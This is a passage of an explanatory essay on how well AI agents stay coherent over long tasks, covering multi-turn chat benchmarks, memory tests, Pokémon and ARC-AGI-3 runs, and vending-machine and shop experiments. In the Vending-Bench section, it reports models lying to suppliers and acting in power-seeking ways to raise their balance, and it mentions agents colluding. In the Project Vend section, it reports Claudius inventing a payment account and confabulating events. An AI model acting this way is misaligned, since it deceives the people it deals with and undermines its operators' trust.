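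The researchers trace this to behaviors such as answering before all the information is in, relying on earlier wrong attempts, neglecting the middle of the conversation, and writing long responses that add assumptions the model later treats as requirements. Unreliability was still around 30 points with the models' randomness set to zero. Having the simulated user repeat everything said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored with complete instructions.

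The set-up is artificial because real users don't give facts one at a time, but a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found the same loss with the information split into only two pieces. The scoring also favored the split version, because the conversation ended as soon as any attempt was correct, so the models got several tries at it and only one at the whole version.

### Newer models on the same test

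The gap has narrowed but not closed. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the fall had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with the bulleted list, and the original fall was about 36% when measured that way.

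In a September 2026 rerun on the same six kinds of task, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newest OpenAI model tested lost about 30% fewer points than the oldest. These figures aren't comparable with those in the 2025 paper, because GPT-4o's gap there averaged 28 points across the tasks. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest gap, so being better at a task does not by itself make a model steadier in conversation.

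Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' earlier replies contribute to their errors. They replayed the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. On average, scores rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the gap. Padding the replacement to the original length made no difference, so the content of the old replies was responsible. Deleting all the old replies is still a poor remedy, because it helped with commands to other software but hurt with code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping.

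Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built seven-message conversations in which the user reveals a detail twice, revises one twice and switches to a related task twice. Each conversation ends with the original benchmark problem, so the original automatic check still works. The table gives accuracy on the whole instruction, then in the changing conversation:

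| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% → 82% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 83% | 77% → 61% | 53% → 50% | 80% → 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the loss in software repair nearly disappeared, while the loss in school maths, a much easier task, didn't shrink at all. That looks like a narrow gain. However, the repair results come from 50 tasks, and GPT-5.1's zero was largely due to reaching its limit of 100 tool calls per message. Code is also the area where the files preserve most of the progress.

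More recent models also do somewhat worse on ordinary follow-up requests. In the benchmark *ToolTurns* (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Some of this drop may reflect the grading, because the grading model didn't have access to evidence from earlier requests and may have marked reused information as unsupported.

Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to hold back an answer or ask for missing details. They then trained each model's final answers to tasks split across several messages to match the answers it gave when it had everything in one message. On maths, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance, and most of the gain carried over to database queries and software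 commands with little extra training. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had some success training models to keep a short running memory of the conversation instead.

These results suggest that the gap is mostly a habit. If so, a company could close the gap within one or two model releases by training against that habit. On a chart, this would look like a sudden acceleration in coherence, even if the same models still lost track of a month-long project.

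### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two tests from 2024 measure whether a system can answer questions about old conversations. For one of them, LoCoMo, pairs of language-model agents with invented personalities and life histories chatted with each other, and people then corrected the inconsistencies (*Hippocampus*, 2026). The usual version has 10 conversations, each with about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens (*AMA*, 2026). Some questions ask for a single fact, while others require combining information from several sessions, working out when something happened or adding general knowledge.

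LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. In the common version, each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of history, according to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026). The benchmark also tests whether a system uses the latest version of a fact and whether it declines to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

The clearest evidence of progress on LoCoMo comes from tests that use the same old model with different memory methods. In *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, scored 73.8% with the whole conversation in its context window and 87.1% with a memory method that retrieved selected evidence. *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 90.6% with the same model and another memory method. Because the model stayed the same, the gain came from better external memory.

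LoCoMo is close to saturated in its usual form, which leaves out the questions that are hardest for a system that makes things up. Researchers typically keep 1,540 of the 1,986 questions, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does, and drop those that *RecMem* (2026) describes as tricks with false premises. The AI Village agents accepted a false premise of this kind when they spent days hunting for a mailing list that had never existed. A whole LoCoMo conversation also takes up less than 2% of a million-token window, so the test no longer requires external memory.

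It is harder to tell whether LongMemEval is saturated. *EnSIMem* reports 92.8% and *Recall What Is Missing* reports 71.2%, both with GPT-4o-mini. The same two methods are only 3.5 points apart on LoCoMo, so part of the difference probably comes from how each team set up and graded the test. Both LongMemEval scores also come from the methods' own developers. If an outside group reproduced the 92.8%, that would be good evidence of saturation.

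### Facts that change

Systems do much worse on some newer tests. The memory method that brought GPT-4o-mini to 87.1% on LoCoMo scored 43.8 out of 100 on another memory benchmark, BEAM.

Models can lose track of facts that change during a conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user revises a price several times and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reports an outdated one. Its earlier replies still contained the old prices, which fits the finding that a model's past words can mislead it. Models scored from 19.6% to 90.0% on the part of the benchmark that includes such cases, so some current models handle them well. No model scored above 64.8% on a part about holding back an action. In another conversation, Grok 4.5 recalled that a user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, then recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats.

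*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) introduces a test made entirely of such changes, in conversations of about 165 or 600 turns. The paper's own memory system, StateMem, beat the other memory systems on this test with both models tested. On LongMemEval, however, StateMem scored 65.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the same model scored 66.6% when given the full history.

Models' performance depends on where information appears in a conversation as well as on whether it changes. *MemOps* (2026), which tests whether models recognise operations on stored facts, found that they generally did better when the relevant passages were next to each other than when other conversation surrounded them. The context window held the information in both cases.

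Documents can deteriorate in the same way when an agent edits them repeatedly. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026), a blog post summarising a Microsoft Research preprint, reports that the best models lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. Rare, severe failures caused most of the damage. Python code was again the exception, with 17 of 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

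### Longer windows, better models or better memory

Longer context windows explain the least of the improvement in long conversations. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro had a million-token window in February 2024 and that Anthropic and OpenAI had caught up by March 2026. It adds that models differ in how reliably they use the space. The losses that Laban and colleagues measured mostly occur in conversations far shorter than these windows. In *Memorilla* (2026), a model given every document did worse than a retrieval method on 15 of 21 measures, but the test put full context at a disadvantage by stretching a 32,768-token window to fit the documents.

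External memory has clearly improved the recall of facts, as the GPT-4o-mini results show. Its advantage seems to shrink when the model already handles a long history well, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The advantage also varies between models. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested five ways of choosing context on LongMemEval. With only the recent part of the history, a Mistral model scored 66.4% and a Qwen model 9.0%. Retrieving the right passages also does not keep a conversation coherent. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every retrieval method it tested lost accuracy when questions arrived in pieces, and that the best method lost the most.

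Coherence therefore depends mainly on how well the model uses the information in its context window. Measured gains in this ability are modest outside programming.

None of these series has enough comparable dated points to show a change in the rate of progress. Laban's test has two results from the same group, possibly with different baselines. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have many results, but the models and grading vary from paper to paper. MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, comes closest to a consistent series. Scale Labs reports scores of 63.19% for GPT-5 Thinking, 63.41% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 65.67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and asked whether 66% might be a soft ceiling. All three models date from 2025, so answering that question would require testing current models.

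## Games that last for hours: Minecraft, Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

A long video game tests memory and coherence together, because the agent has to remember where it has been, keep to a goal through thousands of actions and recover from its own mistakes. Agents have played Minecraft since 2023, then Pokémon, and since March 2026 ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Much of their performance in all three depended on the harness, so these games are also useful for examining how much of the progress came from the models.

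### Voyager's library of programs

In Minecraft, players gather materials and make tools from them, progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond. *Voyager* (2023) had GPT-4 play without seeing the screen. The harness described the surroundings and inventory in text, and GPT-4 wrote JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, software that controls a Minecraft character. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on Voyager, describes it as three agents, with one proposing the next task (the automatic curriculum), one writing the program, and a critic checking whether the program worked.

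Suppose the character has a wooden pickaxe and is near some rock. The curriculum agent might propose making a stone pickaxe. If the first program fails, the critic gives feedback and the action agent tries again. Once a program works, the harness stores it in a skill library. When a later task calls for an iron pickaxe, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for making one, and the harness uses that text and the state of the game to find stored programs that look relevant, which the new program can reuse. Smallville's agents also retrieved memories by similarity, but their memories were unchecked sentences, while Voyager kept only programs that had passed the critic.

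Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier agent, and it reached wooden tools up to 15.3 times faster. These results depended heavily on the agent's design. In ablations, using a random curriculum cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the critic's check cut it by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. The results also depended on the model. In the same harness, the agent found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4.

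### What Claude and Gemini saw in Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player crosses a map of towns and caves, wins eight gym badges, and then must beat the Elite Four and a champion. In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Red. Qingze's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* lists the aids Claude had: screenshots, text read from the game's memory, a navigation tool, a knowledge base, and a second copy of Claude that criticised how the first maintained the knowledge base.

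Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro more help with Pokémon Blue. According to The Decoder, Gemini received data from the game's memory and a text map of the places it had explored. It could also call on two helper agents, one for planning routes and one for boulder-pushing puzzles. The harness summarised earlier messages about every 100 actions.

| Model | Game | Result | Actions or steps |
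|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | 3 badges | about 35,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | finished | about 106,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | finished | 36,801 |
| o3 | Red | finished | 18,184 |
| GPT-5 | Red | finished | 6,470 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | 8 badges, stuck in the last cave | about 230,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | stuck in the last cave | about 30,000 to get there |
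| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | finished in May 2026 | not comparable |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because their developers built different harnesses and counted steps differently. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* also points out that Zhang was still changing his harness during Gemini's first run. He writes in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) that the second run was meant to test those improvements. That run also used a newer version of the model, so nobody can tell whether the harness or the model cut the number of actions by two thirds. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports a drop in steps from o3 to GPT-5. Both models come from the same company, but the step counts still depend on how the harness defines a step.

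Two comparisons used a more consistent set-up. *Orak* (2025) tested several models on Pokémon Red, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0, GPT-4o 38.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.3. Gemini was still ahead of Claude, though by less than the streams suggested. These scores came from text input, and adding screenshots made almost no difference to the two models tested that way, so Claude's difficulty with reading images would have had little effect on its score.

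The other was a race on Pokémon Crystal between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Zhang ran in his own harness in late 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, a second-hand account, reports that the newer model won all 16 badges and finished in 17 days, by which time the older one had four badges. The projection that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days seems to assume a constant pace, since four badges in 17 days is equivalent to 16 in 68. It would be wrong if the model had got stuck for good, as Claude often seemed to.

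### Where the models got stuck

Claude Opus 4.5 took about 50,000 steps to get through one office building, more than it had taken for the whole game up to that point. The key it needed was on the floor, but Claude didn't always notice it, and when it did, it often mistook the key for an unimportant character. A mansion with switches and moving barriers took another 112,000 steps, and Claude kept writing mistakes in its notes during that time.

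In the last cave, Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 reached the cave much sooner, but it tended to dismiss the switches as decoration and was stuck there for months. It reportedly once wrote down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory files. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game.

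The steps show more gradual gains than a count of finished games, which would show nothing from Claude for over a year and then a sudden success. One weak skill delayed everything that came after it. The harness also changed for Opus 4.7. Hershey had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, as qingze notes, and Claude could queue more button presses in a single step. He had also removed some aids, including the critic, so the changes did not all favour the newer model. No one ran Opus 4.6 in the final version of the harness, so it is unclear how much these changes mattered.

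Note-taking improved more visibly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the memory folders of two models after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 hadn't got past the second town, and two of its 31 files recorded almost the same facts about caterpillar-like Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had won three badges. It had sorted its 10 files into folders and listed lessons from its own failures, such as how to fight a Pokémon that puts opponents to sleep.

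### What memorised walkthroughs are worth

In mid-2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, without maps or data from the game's memory. The company published neither the harness nor the number of steps. qingze built a similar harness that gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn and its own notes. The model won the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, which supports the first part of Anthropic's claim. But Fable 5 wrote down which city to visit and what to collect 141 turns before it received an item called Oak's Parcel, even though the prompt had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

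*The Brave Wanderer*, by qingze, describes a second test that kept the model and harness but replaced FireRed with a fan-made game from January 2026, which had no guides to memorise. In 2,000 turns, Fable 5 made as much progress as a human would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It described itself as blocked 905 times, up from 264. It updated its notes about as often as before but didn't connect them well. For example, it walked past a Pokémon Center, later recorded a quest that led there, and was still guessing the building's location nearly seven hours after first seeing it.

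The threefold gap is only a rough measure of how much the walkthroughs helped, because there was one run per game and the new game had harder mazes. Still, the gap makes finished Pokémon games weaker evidence about how an agent copes with an unfamiliar place.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, designed ARC-AGI-3 so that memorised knowledge would help little. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys, clicking on a cell, or both. Players get no instructions and must work out what the keys do and how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 110 harder private ones. Commercial models get their official scores on half of the private games, called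 the semi-private set.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who finished the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that finishes the first three levels at human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

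People can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games in the sense that at least two of the ten testers assigned to each game completed it on first sight. But OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three scores are official, and the last comes from what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness.

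The scoring rule makes this jump look more sudden than it was. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so an agent that would have needed six times as many gets no credit for that level. Models could have improved for several generations while their scores stayed near zero. However, ARC Prize noticed that frontier models tend either to fail to work out a game's rules or to play at roughly human efficiency once they have, which suggests that squaring the numbers doesn't fully explain the jump. With one score now close to 100%, the test has little room left to show whether progress continues to speed up.

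### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explains why such features help. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as much text.

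In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. In the Provider Adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to keep, so access to more of the game's history, in full or as a summary, probably explains most of the gain.

The better score also cost less, $18,817 instead of $26,098. That is still around $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempt. But Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

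### How much belongs to the model

ARC Prize originally held that official scores should involve no special harness, because a generally intelligent system wouldn't need one. Its tests before the release supported this policy. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A score like 97.1% mostly measures how well the harness designers' strategy happens to fit the game.

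OpenAI objects that a bare interface is also a choice of harness, and one that its models weren't trained with and don't use in its products. That seems right as far as the Provider Adapter goes. Keeping a record of one's reasoning is useful beyond puzzle games, and ARC Prize's human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. The Standard harness, though, has the advantage of testing every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results, as answers to two different questions.

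Much of the press coverage mixed them up. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits of its own reporting, many articles set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Putting the published scores side by side gives a rough version of the test that separates the two causes:

| Model | Official or Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
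|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

Astra in the weaker harness beat Sol in the stronger one, on harder games. The score rose 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%, and about 55 of those points came without a change of harness, so the model accounts for most of the rise. The split is approximate because Astra had no room to gain more than 37 points from the better harness, and OpenAI's set-up for Sol may have differed in detail from the Provider Adapter.

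"The model" here includes whatever its developer trained it on. ARC Prize believes that companies' training data covered its two earlier benchmarks densely enough to weaken them as tests, intentionally or not. Practice on similar games could have raised Astra's score in both harnesses.

The division of work between harness and model also shifts as models become able to do what the harness once did. Anthropic had to clear the context window for Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as it approached the limit, but found this unnecessary for Opus 4.5. Voyager's harness was designed around a skill library. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate trial, Astra built a similar collection of programs without such a harness, starting with a maze solver for one game and then adding programs for combat and for dealing with moving patrols.

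It is less clear how far the gain carries over to other games. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and the official harness supplies each frame as text, so the models hardly need to interpret images, the weakness that kept Claude stuck in Victory Road. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), published in the same month as Astra's result, tested frontier models on 500 tasks in Game Boy games and found that they made little progress. It also tried several methods for improving agents through practice, but none raised performance consistently across all the games.

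## Running a shop: Vending-Bench, Project Vend and AutoVend

Current models can handle individual tasks in a small shop, such as writing to a wholesaler, comparing two prices or working out how long 46 cans will last at six or seven sales a day. The difficulty is keeping hundreds of these steps consistent, rather than discovering rules as in ARC-AGI-3. The agent has to base its orders on what is left in the storeroom and its prices on what the last order cost. If it gets one of these facts wrong, it can act on the error for weeks and make further errors as a result.

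*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a vending machine because each step of running one is easy, so an agent's failure is more likely to come from the length of the task than from its difficulty. When an agent fails at a long research problem, either could be the cause.

### One simulated machine

Vending-Bench, which the two founders of the start-up Andon Labs published in February 2025, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent looks up wholesalers on the web and emails them. If the address belongs to a real company, GPT-4o writes the reply from real information about its products. Goods reach a storeroom a few days after the order. A second agent, standing in for a person on site, then stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash.

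GPT-4o also gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2 and normal sales of 10 a day, a price 10% above the reference would cut sales to about 8. The simulator adjusts the result for weekday, season, weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise.

The agent's context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For older information it has a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database it can search by meaning. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task played once,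 for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day context window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | one run only | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

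Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's score, but in one run it sold nothing and ended with $476, its starting money minus 12 daily fees. In its best run, it tracked stock and average sales for each product throughout and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player had missed. So a 2025 model could do the job well, but not reliably. The human's consistency is harder to judge because they played only once, although they thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the task.

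### Breakdowns and the context window

Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, though they sometimes came later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error because the storeroom was still empty, a problem that waiting a day would have solved.

In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When a $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. After a mistake about a delivery, o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Some runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to stock its goods before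 they had arrived, but it noticed the mistake from the date of an email and went back to selling.

Backlund and Petersson looked at whether these failures happened when the context window filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point, while Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the window filled was 0.167, but it rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped 86 days before its window filled. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, since both days come early in a run that ends early.

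Better evidence comes from a test that varied the size of GPT-4o mini's context window. The model did worse with 30,000 or 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, so lack of space was not the main problem. The delivery mistake also points to a failure of coherence. The agents remembered the promised date but misunderstood what it meant, then abandoned the business because of it. Forgetting may still have contributed to some of the later failures, since Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them.

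### Scores since the second version

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and it runs the machine for a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It is scored only on its bank balance at the end. A score of $8,000 on the second version therefore can't be compared with Sonnet's $2,218 on the first.

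| Company | Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± 1,367 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± 1,346 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores. The line rises by $822 a month and matches the scores closely, so progress is steady in dollars but slowing in percentage terms. The newest model, Astra, strongly affects this result. The record rose by roughly $600 a month from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5 in July, which is below the trend, and Astra then added more than $4,300 in September.

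Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, agents would need almost five more years to reach that amount. If it instead kept doubling about every seven months, as it did between February and September, they would need about 15 months. The faster forecast is weak because it relies on only two scores, and nobody has reported a person making $63,000.

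The scores also don't rise with every release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that model as a step back in performance, and it was missing from September's top ten, where the tenth-place score was $7,343. The post also reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used in pursuit of a higher balance. Such behaviour returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes lying to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a rival. A higher balance can therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to lie.

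Bargaining and coherence both affect the balance. According to Andon Labs, the best models find good prices and use their tools at a steady rate all year. The steady tool use is the clearest sign of better coherence, since every model in the first version became much less active after about 120 days. The newer agents also had reminders, so the harness may account for some of the improvement.

A third variant, the Vending-Bench Arena, has several agents compete at the same location. Its scores are easy to confuse with those of the other variants. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a July contest with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that is its score from running alone.

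### Claude's shop at Anthropic

In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent on real customers, who, unlike simulated ones, could argue with it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. Claudius relied on its own notes for anything outside its context window.

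The shop lost money. Claudius turned down a customer who offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. Customers also talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and agents in the AI Village were similarly agreeable.

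Claudius also failed to stick to its decisions. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius's strangest failure lasted from 31 March to 1 April. It described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after recording an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not explain the cause.

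### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, says that weekly losses had become rare and that Claudius was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius customer records, a web browser, reminders, a way to take payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost.

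A second agent called Seymour Cash also began supervising Claudius as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers roughly eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

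Procedures helped more. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time, so its quotes became higher and more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. The model, tools, instructions and customers all changed over the same months, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

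Claudius was still easy to fool. It nearly signed a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, before an employee stepped in. It also offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below the legal minimum. Wall Street Journal reporters tried to break the system and had more success. Futurism reports that the agents in their newsroom, one of them acting as chief executive, started with $1,000 and ruined the business financially by ordering items including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

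### A shop with employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an agent called Luna. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 to work with. Luna found contractors to fit out the shop, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants. It also repeatedly ordered candles, bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff and put them on sale, and made scheduling mistakes that closed the shop for several days.

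Luna had more to do than Claudius, but people still did a good deal of the work behind the scenes. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and sorts out their pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of that report. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's account of a shop with no customers that was still losing money fast. The losses alone are weak evidence about the agent's ability, because the rent is $7,500 a month and a human manager might have failed there too. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders thought the shop was unlikely to make a profit within three months and were counting on better models during the three-year lease.

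Luna's dismissal of an employee in August is more informative. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna acted only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written and forgotten. More than a year after Claudius dropped its decision on discounts, an agent with a newer model still failed to apply its own rules without help.

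### Twenty machines and an inventory rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark in which a single agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines are in factories, campuses, housing, commercial sites and offices, where customers differ in taste and in how much they mind high prices. The researchers estimated demand from the sales records of 99 real machines in China, but had to assume how customers respond to prices.

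The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders arrive at a shared warehouse after three days, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. Each product's appeal to customers is proportional to the square root of how full the machine is, so a product is half as appealing in a quarter-full machine as in a full one.

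Shi and colleagues compared five models with a conventional program that restocks every week. To decide how much to hold, the program estimates demand from the past 30 days and applies a textbook formula:

share of periods in which stock should cover demand = *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*)

Here *u* is the profit lost for each item the shop is short, and *o* is the cost of each leftover item. If a missed sale loses two yuan and a leftover item costs one, the shop should stock enough to meet all demand in two thirds of periods.

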